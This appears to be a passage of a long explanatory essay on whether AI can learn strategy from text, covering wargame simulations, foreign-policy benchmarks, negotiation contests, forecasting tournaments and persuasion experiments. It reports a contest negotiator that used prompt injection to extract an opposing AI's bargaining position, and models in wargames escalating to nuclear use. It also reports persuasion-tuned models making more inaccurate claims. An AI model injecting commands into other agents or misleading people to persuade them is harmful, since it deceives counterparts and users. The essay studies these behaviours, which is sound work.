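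Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of such writing. They usually then train it further on people's judgments of its answers. If the finished model produces a good plan, it may have worked the plan out, written what strategy papers usually recommend, or repeated what happened in a crisis described in its training data. Only a model that can work plans out would be much help in a new situation.

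### Tokens and episodes

The forum contributor guessed that an AI planner would need a quadrillion historical cases. The figure came from counting tokens, because each token is a chance to test a language model's prediction and adjust the model. The contributor's example of an experiment was running a company on a business plan for three months, which yields one data point. Running a quadrillion such experiments one after another would take 250 trillion years.

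The reply that an AI can read everything people have written came with a stronger claim, that any plan a person could devise without first doing groundbreaking experiments is either in those writings or follows from them.

Even learning language takes far fewer than a quadrillion tokens. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of old text, less than 1/18,000 of a quadrillion, and reports reasonable performance on language understanding. The contributor also pointed out that people learn language from far less text than models do, which suggests that the amount needed depends on the learner as well as the subject.

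The more serious problem is that tokens and episodes measure different things. If there were 10,000 books about each of the 95 interstate wars, at 130,000 tokens a book, a model could train on

95 × 10,000 × 130,000 ≈ 124 billion tokens

and would still have read about only 95 wars. More books about the same wars would hardly help it learn whether countries that attack first tend to win. But the books would also describe thousands of ultimatums, supply failures and quarrels between allies. Writing about strikes, lawsuits and business deals would add many more examples of people bluffing and giving way. Text can therefore make up for scarcity when a strategic problem breaks down into parts that occur often. It helps much less when the result depends on how those parts combine.

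The reply also has a weakness. A good plan in the record is useful only to a learner that can tell it from the bad ones. A model trained on everything written up to July 1965 would have had both George Ball's and McGeorge Bundy's memoranda on the Vietnam analogies in its training data, but it would still have had to choose between them, as Johnson did. Later writing shows that Ball had the better case, but that knowledge helps only if the next decision resembles Vietnam.

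### Simulated crises

Researchers have tried to find out what language models learned about strategy from text by putting them in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which one model played all eight countries for 14 days. Each day the countries chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. The researchers ran each combination of model and starting point ten times and scored every action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

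All five models showed some escalation, even when nothing had happened to provoke it. Of the four that had been trained further on people's judgments, GPT-3.5 escalated the most, and its average escalation score rose from 10 to 26 in the scenario without an incident. Nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2% of the actions those four chose. About 7% of the actions chosen by GPT-4-Base, which had not had this further training, were nuclear. Its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it."

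The simulation had no winner, so it could not measure strategic skill. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to escalate from the international relations literature, which covers how conflicts escalate much more than how they de-escalate. They did not test this idea. GPT-4-Base is consistent with it, since its behaviour came from text alone, but that model also follows instructions poorly, and its prompts left out the history of past actions to keep them from being too long. Rivera and colleagues also cite earlier research in which wargames that relied heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use, though those computers had not learned from text.

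Payne's simulation did have winners. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some scenarios had a deadline, and the models did very differently in those.

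| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

(The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.)

If deadlines made no difference, splits as uneven as GPT-5.2's and Claude's would each occur by chance about 6% of the time. The two results are not independent, because three of Claude's four losses with a deadline were to GPT-5.2. Payne also acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other features of those scenarios.

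In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because a random accident in the simulation made GPT-5.2's chosen action more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The rules explain much of this. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough lead ended the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory unless its opponent made an equal one on the same turn. A bargain like the secret missile trade of 1962 would be very hard to reach under these rules. The high rate of nuclear use shows that the models had no firm rule against it, but not that they would misjudge a real crisis.

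The forecasts are better evidence of skill, because the models could not have read the opponent's next move in their training text. Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These errors are hard to judge without a baseline, such as the error from predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move. The models could also fail badly. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Claude had learned how its opponent behaved far from the deadline, which was a poor guide to how it would behave near the end.

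The imaginary leaders closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. One is a young, Harvard-educated president with early foreign policy setbacks, and the other is an unpredictable party leader of humble origins. Payne responds to the objection that the models were only matching patterns from the Cold War by arguing that some historical background is useful and that each model kept its style whichever side it played. The three models also behaved very differently in the same situations, he argues, and often in ways that no Cold War leader did.

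This is a good answer to the suggestion that the models were remembering real crises, since none of those ended in nuclear war, but a weaker answer to the suggestion that they were imitating a genre. The American strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, with nuclear war at the top, and a model could have learned to escalate this way from his books and from thrillers. Payne thinks the models' abilities probably came in part from strategic literature. He also suggests that Cold War writing, which often treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable, may explain why the models used them so readily.

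Some of the models' apparent knowledge of theory came from their instructions. Payne found that the models talked about closing windows of opportunity in every game about a shift of power between the two states, and he took this as support for a theory about rising and declining powers. But in some of these games, the aggressor's instructions included the words "this opportunity may not come again".

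A more direct way to look for surface associations is to keep the crisis the same and change something that should not matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026), nine models chose the last move of a fictional crisis after nine scripted rounds. Only their side had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game with no risk of retaliation. Only the language of the prompt varied, and, as the title indicates, the models were less likely to recommend a launch when asked in Japanese. A model that was only working out the best move would make the same choice in any language, but one that relied on associations from its training text might not, because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons probably differs from English writing about them.

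### Advice without an answer key

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, worked with the company Scale AI to test models on a much larger set of decisions. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) started with 400 scenarios written by experts and swapped in different countries to produce 66,473 questions for seven models. In one scenario, a state that thinks an old border treaty is unfair has to choose between accepting it and rushing troops into the disputed area. The two states might be India and Pakistan, France and Germany, or the United States and Mexico.

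Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most cautious. When the only choice was whether to use force, three of the seven models recommended it to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, Russia or India. The results were mostly the same when the comparison included only scenarios that all five countries shared.

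Jensen and colleagues say that such decisions often have no objectively correct answer, so their benchmark measures preferences rather than skill. The differences between countries suggest that the models drew on what they had read about each one. A good adviser would also treat a border dispute between India and Pakistan differently from one between France and Germany, so this may not be a fault. But unless someone can score the advice, we can't tell whether the models were using knowledge or prejudice.

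The results also bear on the idea that models learn to escalate from their training text. Llama 3.1 8B recommended force about 26 percentage points more often than Llama 3.1 70B when there were three options. They are two sizes of the same model and were probably trained on much the same text, so something besides the text likely affects how often a model recommends force.

### Negotiations with a score

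Negotiations are easier to score, because the two sides either reach a deal or don't, and researchers can set the value of each term in advance. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The negotiators all ran on GPT-4o-mini and met one another in about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer. The contestants had practised on similar exercises, such as the sale of a lamp.

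Negotiators told to be warm reached deals more often. When there were several issues to trade, this earned them more points overall, although they earned fewer points in the deals they reached. Negotiators told to be dominant did better in the deals they reached.

The overall winner had instructions to prepare as negotiation textbooks recommend. Before it spoke, it set its goals and walk-away price, considered what the other side wanted and compared strategies. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it won for itself and the 99th for the total value of its deals to both sides. Since all the competitors used the same model, the difference must have come from the instructions. This is fairly good evidence that a model can use written advice to get better results in a negotiation it has not seen before.

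The evidence on warmth is less clear because the instructions weren't assigned at random. People who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways.

The opponents were also copies of the same model. The negotiator that won the most value for itself used prompt injection, which hides commands in a message to make the other AI reveal its bargaining position. This wouldn't work on a person. People also negotiated with some of the AI competitors, and their ratings of how satisfying the negotiations were had a correlation of 0.54 with the AI negotiators' ratings. This moderate agreement about impressions does not show that the same tactics win as much against people.

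The competition also relied on repetition, since Vaccaro and colleagues calculated that they needed 100 to 200 negotiations per competitor to identify the winner reliably. All the competitors got their basic ability to negotiate from text, and the trials showed which instructions made the best use of it. A government cannot repeat a peace conference to test its ambassador's instructions in this way.

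### Separating reasoning from memory

A model trained on text about the First World War could do well in a simulation of the July crisis of 1914 by recalling how the crisis ended. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) tested this by training GPT-3.5 on a false history in which Austria-Hungary did not declare war and the First World War never happened. The researchers reasoned that if the model had been reproducing memorized history, at least some new simulations should end in peace.

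After training the model on false facts, the researchers ran seven simulations. The model's agreement with real events fell from 43% to 31% on one measure and from 78% to 62% on another, but rose from 8% to 15% on the third. The two drops could mean that the model had relied partly on memory, or that the training made it worse in general. In a separate test, the researchers restored the countries' real names and told the model to follow history, but it matched history less closely than when the names were hidden. This is evidence against simple recall, but GPT-3.5 was a fairly weak model, and a stronger one might make better use of the names.

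Other researchers have hidden the names to see whether models behave differently. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) replaced countries with colours in a wargame and found that most models' answers were about as inconsistent as before. This result offers limited reassurance, because replacing names doesn't always hide the countries. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a model given descriptions of real conflicts with only the country names replaced identified both countries about 45% of the time. When the researchers also removed leaders, capitals, well-known places and other telling details, the figure fell to about 10%. Payne's two leaders had no names, but a model could easily have recognised them from their biographies.

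A simpler way to make sure a model can't remember the outcome is to use a crisis that began after its training ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) did this to study how models interpreted uncertain signals as news arrived. It aimed to observe their reasoning rather than score their predictions.

Another approach is to train models only on old text, as Luo and colleagues did with TypewriterLM. They also made a test of 2,344 historical events, partly to check that the model had not picked up information from after its cutoff date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a study of Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists several other examples, including Ranke-4B, a set of models whose training texts end at dates between 1913 and 1946. A model with a 1913 cutoff could be given the diplomatic telegrams of July 1914 without having been trained on any account of the world war that followed.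 Prompting a modern model to write as a person of the past is much easier but does not seem to work well. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that this produced convincing results with leading models.

It would be impressive if TypewriterLM predicted the July crisis well, because it could not have memorized the outcome. We would learn less from a poor prediction, because the model is small and was trained on relatively little text, and a larger one might have done better.

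Obscure cases are a possible compromise. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, argues that it is too late to write historical questions that no model could ever have seen. But it deliberately uses little-known books, and when models were asked to guess proper names from them as a check for memorisation, they got none right in 240 attempts. A test of strategy could similarly use minor disputes that few people have written about. Records of such disputes are likely to be thin, though, so a model would have less to reason from, and historians would find it harder to judge which of its recommendations were good.

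## Forecasting political events as a test of learning from the record

In forecasting tournaments, such as the one the Good Judgment Project entered, participants predict events that have not happened yet, so a model can't have read the outcomes. Few other political skills offer so many scored trials. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) counted 423,396 scored forecasts on one type of question in a single benchmark. Many forecasters answered the same 3,000 or so questions, so there were far fewer independent outcomes than forecasts, but still far more than 95.

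Many tournaments use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to a ceasefire, 70% to the collapse of a cabinet and 20% to a coup, and only the ceasefire happens. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, so the score is 0.18. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

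If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the score to expect is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is zero when the forecaster gives the true chance, so exaggerating never improves the expected score. The second term is irreducible uncertainty. When the true chance is 80%, even a forecaster who knows this has an expected score of 0.16. But nobody observes *p*, so a poor score may be due to a weak forecaster or hard questions. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that we can therefore only measure forecasters against one another.

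### Statistical models of conflict

Political scientists were forecasting upheavals long before AI could process news reports. In 1994 the CIA began funding a group of academics later named the Political Instability Task Force. Jack Goldstone's 2010 model, which came from this project, used only four facts about a country: its type of government, its infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring states and official discrimination against minorities. It distinguished unstable countries from stable ones two years ahead with more than 80% accuracy, but became less reliable after publication.

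Because upheavals are rare, even a fairly accurate model produces mostly false alarms. Suppose three of 160 countries are about to become unstable, and a model correctly classifies 80% of those countries and 80% of the rest. It will flag two or three of the countries in danger, along with about 31 that are safe. A flagged country then has roughly a 7% chance of instability, which is nearly four times the average but a weak reason to evacuate an embassy.

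Several studies reported that machine learning predicted civil wars much better than simple models did. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan re-examined four of them in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023). All four suffered from leakage, in which information about the answers reaches the model when it should not. Once they corrected the errors, the complex methods did hardly better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical technique.

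One cause was the way researchers filled gaps in their data. Suppose a country's trade figures are missing for the year its civil war began. A method that takes account of the war will insert a figure typical of countries at war. The model learns to associate such figures with war, so it can identify wars in the test data from the inserted figures without having learned how trade relates to war. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar failure in medicine in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

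ViEWS, a conflict early-warning project in Uppsala and Oslo, holds competitions to forecast violence in months that have not happened yet, so entrants cannot fit their models to the outcomes. In the first competition, entrants forecast changes in violence in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021, and a simple combination of all the entries beat the average entry. The 2023/24 competition asked for a range of possible death tolls, with a probability for each, instead of a single best guess. If a country has a 90% chance of no deaths next month and a 10% chance of 5,000, the average is 500, which is not one of the possible outcomes, and the most likely figure is 0, which leaves out the 10% risk.

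The entries also had to compete with very simple benchmarks, one of which treated a country's past twelve months as the range of what might come next. Such benchmarks are hard to beat because places at war or at peace usually stay that way. Governments most want warning of new outbreaks, which have the fewest past examples.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

A language model can read the news about any question, whereas a statistical model needs a table of data about one kind of event. These AI forecasters, or bots, are usually compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites research that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

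ForecastBench, the benchmark that Dominus examined, takes half its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A computer generates the other half from data such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time an AI had done so. Over the whole benchmark, the difference between the system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

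But the superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024. *Not So Fast* (2026), published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, calls the comparison a race that ended two years ago. The people and the newer bots answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for the questions' difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

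Dominus found a more basic problem, which is that entrants can score well by copying the market's price for each market question. The benchmark reports results on the Brier Index, on which, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains, always guessing 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Copying the price would earn about 71. ForecastBench's own baseline models earned 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse than if they had copied it. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was clearly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. We can't tell how heavily the best systems rely on prices, because outside teams do not publish their systems' inputs.

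The forecasting site Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which ten professional forecasters, the Pros, and the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots cannot see the Pros' answers. The score is based on the ratio of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome, and a negative score means that the Pros were more accurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the six contests so far. The last column converts each score into a rough equivalent.

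| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability where the Pros gave 60% to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The summer gap between the Pros and the bots is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935), although the four best individuals were all Pros. That result depended on selecting good bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In the spring, according to Metaculus, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The samples were small, but the bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no questions, which include most questions about elections and wars.

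Even this contest can't detect a small lead. The spring margin of error implies that scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. Metaculus would need about 160 shared questions to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points. A gap of 1 point would take about 2,600 questions, or 26 seasons at the spring's rate.

On 5 September 2026, a bot won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth. This result drew the most attention. The Hindustan Times reported that Jeffrey Liang of Texas had built the winner in less than 150 hours, by his own estimate, and that it beat bots from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Earlier that summer, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning. But a cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on the outcome, and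 the people who enter are not necessarily the best in the world. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the startups compared these results to exhibition matches.

### Practising on questions that already have answers

Developers can improve their bots without waiting for new events. For example, they can take a model whose training text ends in January, give it only the news available in March, and ask about something that happened in June. They can ask the bot the same question repeatedly while changing its instructions or sources, which wouldn't work with a person who already knew the result.

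Developers can also use the results to train the model. They score its forecast against the known outcome, then adjust its parameters towards values that would have scored better. This resembles AlphaGo Zero's training, except that the outcomes come from historical events instead of games. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reported that a fairly small model trained this way matched the accuracy of much larger ones.

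But replaying a question produces new forecasts and no new outcome. If an event with a 20% chance happened, every replay rewards the model for forecasting it as likely. AlphaGo Zero could play on from a similar Go position thousands of times and see how often each side won. A forecaster has to average out luck over many different questions, and much of the luck is common to questions about the same war or recession.

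Leakage is a problem here too. A search engine may return an article updated after the event, or a model's training may have continued past its official end date. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a developer collects questions from 2024 that had answers by the end of 2026, and one asks whether a leader will leave office before 2030. The answer must be yes, because the question would still be open if the leader were still in power.

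*AI forecasting in 2026* does not treat tests on past events as proof that bots equal top forecasters, noting that many of the researchers admit information about the outcomes leaked to the bots. Live tournaments avoid this problem but take months to produce results.

### How much of the future anyone could predict

Bots started far behind the best human forecasters but have caught up. They may now overtake them or level off, and Daniel Reeves expects them to level off. In 2010 he and colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models and found that the markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the models' for sport and 6% smaller for films' box office takings. If thousands of people betting money can barely beat a formula, the formula may already be about as accurate as forecasts can get.

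Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). He argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. He adds that the formula for films already included the number of screens and the volume of Google searches, which separate a blockbuster from a small independent film. Reeves and his colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. When they looked only at games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing record, the best market's error was still only about 4% smaller than the formula's.

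The better evidence for Alexander's view comes from comparing kinds of questions. In the sports data, the markets beat constant guesses of 50% by 0.04 on the Brier score. On Metaculus, where most questions in his comparison concern geopolitics, the Pros beat such guesses by 0.13. So politics is more predictable than football, at least on the questions people choose to ask. These scores don't show how much more accurate forecasts could become.

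To estimate that, Alexander imagined that a market whose traders are at least as good as the Pros gave a 50% chance to an event that then happened. He then asked what probability the best possible AI would have given the event on average, using three past advances as guides.

| Size of the AI's advance over the best people | Average probability for an event that happens |
|---|---|
| As large as the markets' advance over simple models | 54% |
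| As large as the lead of Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, over the Pros | 56% |
| In proportion to the gap between top chess players and the best programs | 62% |

These figures look small partly because they are averages. Suppose a well-calibrated AI gives a 64% chance in half of many such markets and 36% in the other half. Most of the events that happen will be ones it put at 64%, but some will be ones it put at 36%, so its average forecast for the events that happen will be 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54%. Even the lowest estimate therefore implies that the AI's forecasts typically differ from a 50% market by 14 points, and the highest implies a difference of about 25.

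Alexander calls his arithmetic "napkin math", and none of the three comparisons measures a limit on forecasting accuracy. The evidence for Samotsvety's lead is its own account of its record. The limit surely varies by subject. If Gartzke is right that wars begin for reasons the participants could not see beforehand, the limit will be low for predicting which crises end in war, even if it is high for predicting who wins elections.

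Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events has held so far, but only narrowly. Bots were 20 points behind a team of Pros in the spring of 2025, when the essay appeared, and have since caught up with the team but not passed it. Metaculus (2026) projected in February 2026 that AI models would pass the Pros by mid-2027.

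The reason given for the prediction, that trained people are already close to the limit of accuracy, has less support. Superforecasters beat ordinary forecasters by a wide margin, and Samotsvety appears to beat other professionals, so earlier guesses about the limit would have been too low. The present tie between bots and people doesn't show that a limit exists either, because bots that start from market prices and human commentary would tend to end up near human accuracy anyway. The prediction also allows people "simple automated tools", and many top forecasters already use AI for research. If a Pro may consult the best bot, it will be very hard for the bot to win by much.

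### From forecasts to decisions

Tournament questions are mostly about how likely an event is, whereas a strategist needs to know what a choice would cause. Researchers are only starting to test whether AI can forecast the effects of choices, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Even a correct answer may reflect a confounder, such as an economy already in trouble.

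The institute's researchers are studying this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times to check a forecast of that decision's effect. They can use the game to test whether AI distinguishes a choice's effects from mere correlations, but not whether its causal forecasts about real politics are right.

Choosing among plans also favors those whose chances a forecaster has overestimated, a problem that doesn't arise when the forecaster only answers questions. Suppose a government asks an AI to rate 100 plans, each of which really has a 50% chance of success, and the AI's estimates are typically off by 10 points. The highest-rated plan will probably be rated around 75%, and the government will pick it because of that error. The overestimate grows as a planner considers more options, and errors are likely to be largest for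 unusual plans, for which the record offers the least guidance.

AI systems also don't always act on their own forecasts. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on the football World Cup. In 24% of the bets, the agent went against the outcome its own reasoning favoured, and 68% of the agents would have ended with more money if they had sized their bets to match their stated probabilities.

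A forecast alone can't show whether something is worth attempting. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, which his movement supports, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. He stayed hopeful because he doubted they were good at such unusual questions. But he could have accepted the figures and still kept supporting the treaty, since a small chance may justify the effort if the stakes are high enough. Both figures also include a guess about how hard the treaty's supporters will try.

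## Persuasion and campaigning, where trials are plentiful

A campaign can measure a message's effect instead of forecasting it, by showing the message to one random group of people and something irrelevant to another, then asking both groups how they will vote. Because chance decides who sees the message, party loyalty and other confounders should be about equal in the two groups. The answers arrive within days, and each one is like the score of a very small episode.

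The scores are noisy, so the campaign needs a lot of them. Suppose 50% of voters support a candidate and the message would raise this to 51%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the change, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.01² ≈ 39,200

The first 2 appears because both groups' results are uncertain, whereas the historian with 95 wars compared one win rate with a fixed 50%. The whole trial takes about 78,000 people. It would take 150,000 years for that many wars to occur, but Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) report in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* that a survey respondent costs about $2.50. The campaign would therefore pay slightly less than $200,000. It could pay much less by also asking people's opinions before the message. If their answers before and after have a correlation of 0.9, each group needs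 only about 7,400 people.

### What campaigns learned from testing

The trials first showed that most campaigning barely changes votes. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had zero average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They added nine experiments of their own with Working America, a labour organisation that canvasses voters. These provided ten times as much statistical evidence about personal contact as the earlier literature, and their average effect was also zero.

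They found two rare exceptions. Contact could work when a candidate had taken unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in finding voters it could persuade. Contact long before election day also seemed to work if researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect decayed.

Experiments could help find persuadable voters. In a summary of their research, Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America ran early trials and then concentrated on the kinds of voters who had responded. In one state this produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, a large gain over choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition.

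Advertisements have small effects too. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements during the 2016 presidential campaign, in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. An experiment with about 580 people can reliably detect only an effect of 12 points or more, so each result was weak evidence on its own, but the pooled results were far more precise. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which corrects some of the published figures, puts the average effect on vote choice at 0.7 percentage points, with an equally large standard error. The average effect on a candidate's favourability was 0.056 points on the survey's rating scale. Neither average differed much between Democratic and Republican viewers, or between battleground states and the rest. The largest weekly estimate for favourability was 0.43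 points, nearly eight times the average, so a campaign that had run only that test might have concluded that its advertisement was exceptionally effective.

Small effects can still be worth comparing. Hewitt and colleagues obtained every test of a candidate advertisement that the company Swayable ran for American campaigns in 2018 and 2020. All the advertisements supported Democrats. The archive covers 617 advertisements, 146 experiments and about 500,000 people, and the campaigns could not withhold disappointing results.

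| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Typical difference between advertisements (standard deviation, points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The 1.4 is the corrected figure from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. The differences between advertisements are about half the size of the average effect, so advertisements 50% better or worse than average are common.

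Nobody has found a reliable way to predict which advertisements will work. Research assistants recorded features that scholars and consultants consider important, such as whether an advertisement was negative, stirred up anger or cited facts. In 39 comparisons across elections, Hewitt and colleagues found only one feature that consistently predicted success. Pushier advertisements improved opinions of the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but they were no better at winning votes. Features that had seemed to help in 2018 no longer seemed to in comparable races in 2020. Half a million respondents were enough to measure advertisements accurately in one election, but not to find general rules that held in the next one.

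So a campaign has to run new tests on its own advertisements. If two presidential advertisements differ by 0.3 points, proving which is better would take more than 430,000 people per advertisement. But the campaign only has to choose one. A test with 10,000 people per advertisement costs $50,000, and the better advertisement will score higher about two times in three.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million and concluded that they should spend 10 to 13% of the money on testing. They assumed that $200 of television advertising gains one vote, so $5 million buys 25,000 votes. If the campaign spends a tenth of it on tests and finds an advertisement 30% better than average, the remaining $4.5 million buys 29,250. The 4,250 extra votes are several times the margin that decided Florida in the 2000 presidential election. The calculation assumes that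 the advertisements people respond to in a survey are also the ones that work on television.

### Training a model on scored conversations

Conversations with AI have larger effects than advertisements and also produce training data. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the interaction, usually a conversation of about nine minutes. GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written. About 40% of the effect remained a month later.

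The researchers then tried two ways of training models on earlier conversations. The first was behaviour cloning, in which they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This increased persuasion by 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the second, they trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict, at each point, how much the person's opinion would change. The persuader then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the largest predicted change. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of models whose weights are public.

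The difference is likely because a conversation can be very persuasive when the person was easy to persuade, just as a weak StarCraft player can beat a weaker one. Copying such conversations would teach a model little. The prediction model also learned from failed conversations, and it could compare several replies to the same person. It made a small model that could run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained extensively gained only about 0.6 points.

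Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some methods that work for human campaigners, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to never added more than one point, despite widespread fears about personalised propaganda. Using ten times as much computing power in training added an estimated 1.6 points, less than half the gap between two versions of GPT-4o of the same size that differed only in their later training.

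But the most persuasive methods also made models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training on the scores reduced accuracy by about two points. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since a model told to invent information made more of them without becoming more persuasive. More likely, models that made more claims ran out of good ones, and the score did not penalise them for it.

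### AI against debaters and canvassers

These experiments compared AI models with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first released as a preprint in June 2026) compared them with people in 18,978 typed conversations. The AI models used the instruction about facts that had worked best in the 2025 trials. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and a control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

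| Human persuaders | Change of opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours each at the researchers' expense, and they could win up to £1,000. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person.

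Then 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could question the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have said at any point. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, an increase that could be due to chance.

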